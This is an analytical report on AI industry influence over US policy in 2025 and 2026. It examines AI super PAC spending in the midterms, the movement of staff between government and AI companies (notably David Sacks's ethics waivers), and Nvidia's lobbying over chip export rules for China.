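Graham had said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and a group supporting Andrews ran an ad claiming that data centres were bankrolling Graham's campaign, according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. A poll in the last week of the campaign had the two level at 48%, and Andrews won, in a state that usually elects Republicans easily. The industry's support gave its opponents an argument, so some of the money meant to help Graham may have hurt her.

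White's count from the morning after the election combines AI and crypto money. The two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races with a result by then. They had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning sides. About $64 million of the losing total was crypto money that Fairshake and its allies spent in Ohio, where they failed to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

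Counted separately, AI groups did almost as badly in the races on White's list. They spent money in nine of the 12 races. Their candidate lost in six and won in two, and in the ninth, in North Carolina, two AI groups helped opposite sides at different stages. But the six losses involved only about $7 million, less than a tenth of the $79 million. In one of the two wins, a Colorado House race, the groups backing the winner want stricter AI rules, so Leading the Future probably does not consider it a success.

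Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans either camp supported in the closest races lost. Democrats won control of Congress, which Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, attributes to Trump's agenda, the Iran war and rising costs. All six losing candidates backed by AI groups were Republicans, so the national swing counted against each of them, and their losses do not prove that the money had no effect.

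Suppose a swing against the party costs a Republican candidate six points, and ads funded by the AI industry win back two. If the candidate would have won by three points in a normal year, they lose by one, and the race is counted as a loss even though the ads worked. The opposite error is just as easy in a good year for the party, when a candidate can win even if the ads had no effect.

Sherrod Brown's two campaigns also show why an election result alone is weak evidence of what outside spending achieved. In 2024, a good year for Republicans, crypto groups spent $40 million on the race and he lost. In 2026, a good year for Democrats, they spent $64 million and he won. His loss does not show that the money was decisive, just as his win does not show that it was useless.

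The six losses also share a cause, so they are not six separate tests. A more informative test would compare how much ground Republicans with AI money lost since earlier elections with how much similar Republicans without it lost. White's list allows one very rough comparison. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, lost with $81,000 of help from AI groups, and Graham lost with more than $4 million. Both states normally vote Republican. This suggests that the swing mattered more than the money, but two races can't show whether the money added a point or two to a candidate's vote.

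### Public opinion and the donors' retreat

Voters had stronger feelings about data centres than about AI policy in general. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, Stan reports. According to Campaign Legal Center, Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also says opposition to data centres shaped some key races.

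This fits Culpepper's theory that business does worse on issues voters notice. But a senator who learned from South Carolina to avoid data centres could still vote for preemption with little risk.

AI was becoming a bigger issue, but it is hard to say how many votes it changed. In July, after most of the large primaries, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone. A CNN poll in September found that more than 75% of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, but people with these concerns can still vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

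Some donors have pulled back. Leading the Future had told *The New York Times* that the Brockmans' second $25 million would come in early 2026. In June, Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that they had "no plans to donate more at this time", and that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) also reports that a group of OpenAI employees planned to put more than $200,000 into the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

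Altman's remark should not settle whether the spending worked, since he could measure its effect no better than anyone else. OpenAI also had good reason to distance itself from an unpopular super PAC. Brockman's message refers to the super PAC's effect on the company and its staff, not to lost elections. He wrote it in the same month as the Bores primary, five months before the general election. The retreat is better evidence that the spending was hurting OpenAI's reputation. Investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave twice as much, have fewer customers and employees to offend.

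### Whether the money deters other legislators

A super PAC could lose most of its races and still get what it wants if its attacks persuade other legislators not to regulate AI. Bores warned of this during his campaign, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). White told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would make little difference to AI law, and that the super PACs were mostly sending a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks were telling politicians that those who push for regulation without the industry's input can expect attacks from Leading the Future, and those who lead on regulation can expect help from Public First.

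Think Big's $8 million would be a high price for donors to pay to keep one person out of the House, but a low one if it deterred 20 state legislators from sponsoring bills. The more legislators fear being targeted, the fewer campaigns the super PAC has to pay for.

Deterrence by super PACs is hard to detect because no filing records a legislator's decision to quietly drop a bill. Press coverage will also tend to make the threat look weaker than it is, because people who defy a super PAC talk to reporters about it, while those who give in have good reason to keep quiet.

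The public evidence mostly shows politicians defying the AI super PACs. Lasher campaigned on AI safety in the same race in which Leading the Future was attacking Bores as a warning to others. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a seat in the state senate. Legislators in Connecticut and Illinois passed their AI bills while Think Big was attacking Bores, and Trahan proposed a federal floor two weeks after the November election. However, these politicians faced different risks. Fiefia ran in a single state district, and a legislator who votes with a large majority is a less obvious target than the one who wrote the bill.

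Public First's money makes attack spending less of a threat to legislators, and Fairshake never faced opposition of this kind. Legislators who watched the Bores race saw $8 million spent attacking him and $15 million spent supporting him. But they also saw him lose, and may prefer to avoid being at the centre of a $23 million fight.

A researcher could test for deterrence by tracking who sponsors AI bills. If attack ads deter legislators, sponsorship should have fallen after the first ads ran in late 2025. It should have fallen most among legislators who were about to run for Congress or faced a close primary, compared with those in safe seats who had no plans to seek another office. Interviews with staff would also help, because sponsor lists omit bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce.

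Leading the Future ended the 2026 elections with just over $20 million in the bank, enough to pay for two more campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores.

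## People who move between AI companies and government

Unelected officials and advisers write much of AI policy. Some come from AI companies or their investors, and others go to work for them afterwards. Studies of other industries show that such moves can bias decisions and that clients pay former officials for their connections. The best-documented case in AI is David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI for more than a year while keeping hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. His advice could raise the value of those investments, but nobody has shown that they changed his advice.

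Officials who hope to work for an AI company may go easy on it, and former officials may sell access to their old colleagues. Officials who came from a company may also sincerely share its outlook, which is a form of cultural capture. A ban on lobbying after leaving office would help only with the sale of access.

These moves also have an innocent reason. Few people know how to test frontier models, and most of those who do work for the companies that build them. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) makes the general case that government should be able to recruit top people from the private sector. Britain's AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. A government that refused to hire such people would have to rely more on what the companies told it, so it might reduce cultural capture only by making information capture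 worse.

### What a connection is worth

Clients might pay a former official for expertise or for contacts. To separate the two, *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examined how lobbyists' revenue changed when a US senator they had once worked for left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about tax or health care, but they had lost a contact in the Senate.

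*Revolving Door Lobbyists* found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or sat on more powerful committees. An early draft of the paper found similar effects for former House staff only if their old boss had been senior or well placed.

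The drop did not continue an earlier trend, and it also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). These findings make it less likely that the drop occurred because the senator and the lobbyist were both already in decline.

In a summary of their early results, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2010) suggested that lobbyists earn more from their contacts than from their expertise. A 24% fall in revenue does not establish this, because the other 76% could come from expertise, other contacts or both. The study also measures what clients pay for access, not whether that access changes laws.

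### Whether officials favour future employers

Most regulators make too few comparable decisions for anyone to measure favouritism, but patent examiners make many. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not choose easy cases from firms they liked.

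Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. On the lower estimate, a firm that would normally have 67 out of 100 applications approved would have about 75 approved. These patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

Examiners might have been lenient toward a future employer because they thought highly of the firm, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for signs of job-hunting. They found that examiners were also lenient toward other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which is consistent with wanting to work in an area without knowing which firm will offer a job. Examiners were more lenient in years when firms were hiring. Those who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not.

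Tabakovic and Wollmann think unspoken understandings are more likely than explicit deals. They also caution that their results do not justify banning such moves. A ban could discourage talented people from joining the patent office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

Studies of other regulators have often found no such bias. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research that found little evidence of capture among bank examiners. They also cite a study of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that law firms that defended companies against the agency hired its harsher prosecutors. This suggests that officials can impress a future employer by being tough.

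Companies also hire more former regulators when regulation tightens. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* estimates that a large increase (one standard deviation) in the restrictiveness of an agency's rules leads the affected firms to appoint 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators. The firms may want help weakening the rules, or just understanding them. AI companies would have both reasons as the laws in California, New York and the EU take effect.

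In AI, officials are most likely to favour a future employer when they make decisions about one company at a time, as with export licences, defence contracts and government tests of new models. There are too few large developers for a study like the one on patents.

### David Sacks's part-time post

In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, for the new post of White House AI and crypto czar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), cited press reports from the time that Sacks did not want to give up Craft or go through a formal confirmation process.

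Sacks therefore became a special government employee, a status meant for temporary experts. Such employees can keep a private job but may serve only 130 days in a year. Sacks's plan to work half-time only just fitted this limit, since a normal working year has 260 days.

Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on matters that could affect their finances. The appointing official can waive the ban if the employee's interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect their work. Sacks received a waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dates the AI waiver to March, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dates it to June. The White House had to consult the Office of Government Ethics but made the final decision. Trump had fired the head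 of that office a month before the crypto waiver, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*.

Weiss (2025) reports in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own. He also agreed to sell his stakes in Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI. The White House reasoned that his remaining crypto interests were small because they made up less than 3.8% of his investments. But a percentage is a poor measure of temptation for a very rich person, since someone with $1 billion invested could still have up to $38 million at stake.

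The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks had kept, directly or through Craft, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His AI waiver listed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests. It classed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 companies had "AI" in their names. The White House said many of the software companies did not yet use AI in any important way, though they probably would. The public filings leave out the value of the stakes, so the count does not show how much money was involved. The White House said Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, more than 99% of the holdings that could create a conflict.

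While in the post, Sacks helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, argued for looser limits on chip exports and supported the GENIUS Act on stablecoins. He also helped shape Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that the White House shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, and that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the measure for months.

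Sacks's policies and investments overlap most clearly in crypto. His firm, Craft, owned 7.8% of BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers, a stake worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. After the GENIUS Act passed, BitGo advertised that its service fitted the new rules perfectly, and two months later it filed to go public. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained "no specific benefit for BitGo", which may be true, but a law that helps a whole industry also helps its investors.

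The *All-In* podcast, which Sacks hosts with other investors, also sought to profit from his access. It asked sponsors for $1 million each for a private reception and other events around an AI summit that Trump attended, The New York Times reported. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, insisted on a second host for the summit. Sacks's spokeswoman said the reception never took place and the podcast lost money on the event.

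Sacks says that selling his holdings cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics approved his waivers. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, calls them "sham ethics waivers" and compares them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks could have lost money by selling some investments and still gained from policies that helped the ones he kept.

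Causation is again hard to show under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Trump wanted American companies to dominate AI and picked an adviser who agreed, so Sacks might well have given the same advice if he had sold all his holdings. A policy that helped Craft's companies and that other opponents of regulation thought was a mistake would be better evidence of self-dealing. The closest example in the public record is Sacks's advice on chip exports, which alarmed some White House colleagues, but his spokeswoman says that none of his holdings benefited from the largest resulting deal.

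### Sacks after the White House post

In September 2025 Warren and other Democrats asked Sacks whether he had exceeded his 130 days, according to Senator Warren's office (2025). He left the post in March 2026. An administration official confirmed his departure to The Daily Signal, which reported that his 130 days, not all consecutive, had run out.

Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Fortune (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the council's members, along with Marc Andreessen, one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar (Duster, 2026).

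Two executives at Craft are directors of Innovation Council Action, the group that promised to spend around $100 million on the midterms. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found their names in a Utah company filing that lists three directors. Craft says that it is not a donor and that its employees may join non-profit boards in a personal capacity. The $100 million never appeared, and the group's super PAC closed without raising or spending anything.

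Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025. In autumn 2026 he made the same accusation against AI companies that wanted the government to coordinate a slowdown, and Innovation Council Action repeated his argument.

### Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan

Michael Kratsios, the council's other co-chair, worked for the investor Peter Thiel before serving as US chief technology officer in Trump's first term. He then became an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and sells to the Pentagon. In 2025 he returned to government as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The post is full-time and requires Senate confirmation, so he had to disclose his finances and reach an ethics agreement before the vote.

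Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the same office as senior policy adviser on AI.

Kratsios and Krishnan worked on the AI Action Plan, which called for removing regulations that slow AI down. The plan resembles what their former employers would have wanted, but Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's executive order on AI and chose people who agreed with him. Their technical background may have improved the plan, which recommended more research on how AI models work and better ways to test them.

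### Former officials at AI companies

AI companies have hired many people from government. The table gives some prominent examples.

| Person | Public post | Role at an AI company | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Clegg | British deputy prime minister until 2015 | Led Meta's global affairs, 2018 to 2025 | Three years |
| George Osborne | British finance minister until 2016 | Joined OpenAI to work with national governments | Nine years |
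| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic from October 2025 | 15 months |
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the US National Security Agency until February 2024 | Joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 | Four months |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Head of the US AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | Joined Anthropic in 2025 | A few months |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff until January 2021 | Joined Anthropic's board in February 2026 | Five years |

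Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up what is now Britain's AI Security Institute. Former British ministers had to consult an advisory committee about jobs they took within two years of leaving office. The committee told Sunak that people could see his new roles as giving the companies unfair access and influence. It said he should not lobby the British government for them until July 2026, two years after he left office. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it a few days after its letters to Sunak were published. Sunak said he would advise on global trends rather than British policy and give his pay to charity.

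The study of Senate staff suggests that connections lose value when the contacts lose power. Sunak's party was in opposition when he took the jobs, and Kelly had worked for an administration that Trump's had replaced. Their new employers may have wanted their knowledge, prestige or foreign contacts more than access to their own governments. Nakasone's contacts were probably more useful, since he had left the NSA only four months before joining OpenAI. OpenAI said it wanted his cybersecurity expertise, and it did need it.

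Anthropic's appointments partly reflected the change of government. Its recruits from the Biden administration caused friction with Trump's officials, and it later gave a board seat to Liddell, who had worked in Trump's first White House. But Liddell had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft, a good qualification for the board of any technology company.

There seems to be no public evidence that Sunak or Kelly favoured a future employer while in office. Kelly's institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024, which is slight evidence that she did not favour one of those two companies over the other.

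### Fellows whom outside donors pay

Congress and federal agencies also use staff whose salaries come from outside donors. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, recruits people with technical expertise and pays them to work in government for a year or two. Politico reported in October 2023 that its fellows worked on AI for senators, congressional committees and several federal departments. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

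Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination, and toward speculative disasters. They also feared that the policies the network favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would protect leading developers. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what to think and that its funders did not choose or place them.

This influence would count as capture only if an AI company was behind it or a donor stood to profit, because a donor who wants stricter rules is not a regulated industry. Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic make it reasonable to ask whether either was true. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he reportedly moved his stake into a non-profit in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. These ties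 don't show that Anthropic directed any fellow's work.

Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund a group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Any laws resulting from the fellows' work would regulate those companies.

Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as free staff labour describes both programmes almost literally. Offices that request a fellow are probably already more interested in AI, so comparing offices with and without fellows would not show how much the fellows changed. A programme with more requests than fellows could assign fellows by lottery and compare the bills and amendments produced by the offices that received one and those that did not.

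### Where the conflict rules stop

The criminal law that required Sacks to get waivers also applies when an official is negotiating for a job with a company, but not when the official merely hopes for an offer. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners were lenient toward firms that never hired them, and the law would not cover most of that leniency.

The law also applies only to "particular matters". These include a decision about one company or a rule aimed at one industry, but generally not a broad policy that affects many different interests. An official with AI investments might therefore need a waiver to work on safety rules for AI developers, but not to work on a national plan for economic growth that relies heavily on AI.

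Other ethics rules usually bar new officials for one year from working on cases that directly involve a recent employer, such as a contract or a lawsuit. President Biden issued an order extending this to two years for his appointees, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Even the two-year rule would not have stopped a former Scale AI executive from working on policies that helped AI companies in general.

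Stricter rules could deter some people whose expertise the government needs. Requiring advisers to publish the value of their remaining stakes and the date of each sale would probably deter fewer people than a ban on holding stakes. The New York Times could not determine whether Sacks had profited from his government service because his filings left out both details.

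## Nvidia and the rules on selling chips to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. It has spent little on elections, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, can talk directly to President Trump. In 2025 Trump twice agreed to let Nvidia sell previously blocked chips to China, each time for a share of the revenue. Huang had met him shortly before both decisions. But Huang also had access to Trump before decisions that went against Nvidia, and Trump had reasons of his own to relax the rules. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would ban sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China for at least 18 months.

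### What the rules restrict

Since 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Biden administration introduced the rule to keep the chips from the Chinese military and to slow China's progress in AI. Chinese companies design AI chips too, but they struggle to make enough good ones, partly because other export controls stop them from buying the most advanced manufacturing equipment.

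The rules define a restricted chip mainly by how fast it calculates, so Nvidia designed slower chips for China. The H20 has about a seventh of the computing speed of the H100, which American developers use. But the H20 has faster memory, which makes it useful for running trained models. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200.

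### The H20 decisions

In early April 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to restrict sales of the H20 to China. Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1 million. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped the plan after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. That same day, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for those sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell.

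Huang kept arguing that the controls were a failure and met Trump again on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. *The New York Times* reported that Huang had persuaded Trump with help from David Sacks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said instead that the chips were part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. Twenty security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked Lutnick to reverse the decision.

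In August, after another meeting between Huang and Trump, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said that he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. On $1 billion of sales, the lower rate would save Nvidia $50 million. Trump's own account is unusually direct evidence that Huang influenced the price of the licences, but it doesn't show that he influenced the decision to grant them.

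The H20 had been legal to sell to China under President Biden and for Trump's first three months back in office, so the July decision left the rules no looser than they were in January 2025. It also had little practical effect, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### From Blackwell to the H200

Nvidia also wanted to sell China a slower version of its Blackwell chips. Trump suggested that he might discuss this with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at their meeting in October 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, talked him out of it. Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

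Huang appeared with Trump at an investment forum on 19 November (photograph in Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026) and met him at the White House on 3 December. The next day senators from both parties, including the Republican Pete Ricketts, introduced a bill to block sales of chips better than the H20 for 30 months. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips, including one from Nvidia's rival AMD.

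| Decision | Known contact between Huang and Trump | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: H20 needs a licence | Mar-a-Lago dinner days earlier | Lost |
| July and August 2025: H20 licences | Meetings in both months | Won, but had to give up 15% of revenue |
| October 2025: no Blackwell sales | Continuing contact | Lost |
| December 2025: H200 sales allowed | Forum in November, meeting five days earlier | Got an older chip than it wanted and had to give up 25% |

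Huang was in touch with Trump before all four decisions, but only those in July and December went Nvidia's way, so the contact alone can't explain the outcomes.

The government granted H200 licences in May 2026, but Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that sales of the chip in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there, though it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

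### The GAIN AI Act

Congress also considered restricting Nvidia's sales to China. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the House did not.

Some of Nvidia's largest customers supported the bill that Nvidia opposed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft backed it publicly and that Amazon had told Senate staff it did too. Anthropic also supported it. All three needed large numbers of AI chips, which were scarce, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, who would have had less computing power. The companies may also have been sincerely worried about security, but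 their support is no better evidence of the public interest than Nvidia's opposition.

Congressional leaders left the GAIN AI Act out of the final bill in December 2025, the same week they rejected preemption of state AI laws. Faisal reports that Nvidia had lobbied against the act with the White House's support. That support cannot fully explain why Nvidia won, because the White House had also supported preemption. Both outcomes fit Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the side defending existing policy has the advantage, since Nvidia needed Congress to do nothing about chips and the supporters of preemption needed it to act.

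Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million to defeat his bill, according to the Associated Press's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). Nvidia reported spending $4.95 million on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks probably attributed the whole total to one bill, though some of that money surely went to other issues.

Nvidia also gave $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom, five times its lobbying spending for the year. Huang told senators the gift was for "the United States ballroom" and not for Trump. Permission to sell a chip in China can be worth billions, so even a slightly better chance of getting a licence could be worth more than Nvidia spent on the gift and lobbying. That does not show that the gift affected any decision.

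### The next defence bill

In 2026 supporters of chip controls tried again with three measures for the next defence bill. As Faisal describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks champions in the Senate, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.
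- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The measures had support from both parties well before Huang's resignation. A House committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee agreed to add the Senate version to that chamber's defence bill.

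In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a group of trade associations that asked Congress to leave the Chip Security Act out. They argued that even the impression of more government control over American technology would make foreign customers trust it less. Roll Call notes that Anthropic was the main exception to the industry's opposition. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies also lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions.

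Because the House and Senate texts differed, party leaders and committee chairs had to agree on common wording. They softened the MATCH Act so that foreign companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but would not face an outright ban. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. He had not publicly supported the measures before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so the details could still change.

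Huang's access to Trump is less useful with the defence bill than it was with the licences. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. The bill's must-pass status helped Nvidia in 2025 only because the company got the GAIN AI Act removed first.

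### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. American officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, though the Justice Department has reached no conclusion. The department is also criminally investigating whether Megaspeed violated export controls. Huang says he never gave her confidential information and did not think she was a spy.

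Huang offered to return a few days later, but the board refused. On 22 November Trump publicly called for his reinstatement, and the next day the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump had called Huang twice while he was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

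The board said government input had left it confident that Huang posed no security risk (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026). It also had commercial reasons to bring him back. Employees and investors had signed a petition for his return, and Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher after the announcement.

In this episode a president influenced a company, which is the reverse of regulatory capture. But the episode may make capture more likely later. Trump has publicly vouched for Huang, and so would be embarrassed if investigators found that Nvidia had broken the rules. Huang owes Trump a favour and may be less willing to oppose him on other subjects.

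### What Huang told the Senate

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Senators from both parties criticised him. Warren said he had put profit ahead of national security, and that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Senators also asked about Trump's personal investments in Nvidia. Trump attacked Warren and other senators online that day, and wrote that if Congress found nothing, Huang "should be allowed to focus on growing NVIDIA" (Xinhua, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy*, 2026).

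Huang said that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. He worded this more carefully in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), where he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to buyers it thought were passing them on to China or would do so. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

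That wording leaves open how thoroughly Nvidia investigated. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting the company's data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports Huang saying that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to have some of the boxes examined. He still maintained at the hearing that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. The government depends heavily on Nvidia to notice and report such signs, which makes information capture a real risk.

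Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking chips. Like other voluntary safety measures, this could either give Congress a reason to drop compulsory tracking or show that it is practical. Scott approved the Chip Security Act anyway, which suggests that Nvidia's measure did not work as a substitute.

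Whether Nvidia complied with the rules is also a separate question from whether it captured the regulators, because a company that obeys every rule may still have persuaded the government to write weak ones.

### Other reasons for the decisions

Trade bargaining explains the timing of the H20 decisions fairly well. The government restricted the chip as Trump's tariff war with China was escalating and allowed it again after the two countries reached a truce. Lutnick said the chips were part of the deal. Bargaining explains the H200 decision less well, because that decision came more than five weeks after the summit with Xi and without any announced concession from China. Trump may have wanted to preserve good relations before Xi's visit to Washington in 2026.

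The money can't have mattered much to the federal budget. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s in China, the government's 25% would be $2.5 billion, enough to cover about three hours of federal spending. But it let Trump present the sales as a good deal for taxpayers. The payment is hard to justify on security grounds, because giving the Treasury a quarter of the price doesn't make a dangerous chip any safer to sell to China. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, which may be why Trump called the payment a tariff.

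Huang argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology, because developers who use Nvidia's chips write programs for its software and the Chinese chipmaker Huawei loses customers. He told the senators that if America cuts China off, it will concede a large share of the world market and never win it back.

Whether Huang is right depends on what Chinese companies would buy otherwise. Suppose they want 100,000 chips, Huawei can make only 60,000, and the Chinese government makes sure they buy all of those. The first 40,000 H200s would then take no sales from Huawei and would give China more computing power. If Huawei could supply all 100,000, each H200 might replace a Chinese chip, as he hopes. Huawei's limited production makes the first case more realistic for now. So far the H200 has sold too poorly in China for the decision to have done much good or harm.

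Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the H200 decision is a stronger candidate for capture than the H20 reversal, because it went beyond what Biden had allowed. One contestable view is that the public interest lies in putting security ahead of chip sales. In a Reagan Institute survey, 64% of Americans wanted to prioritize stopping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell abroad (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). By that standard, the decision moved policy away from the public interest and toward Nvidia's.

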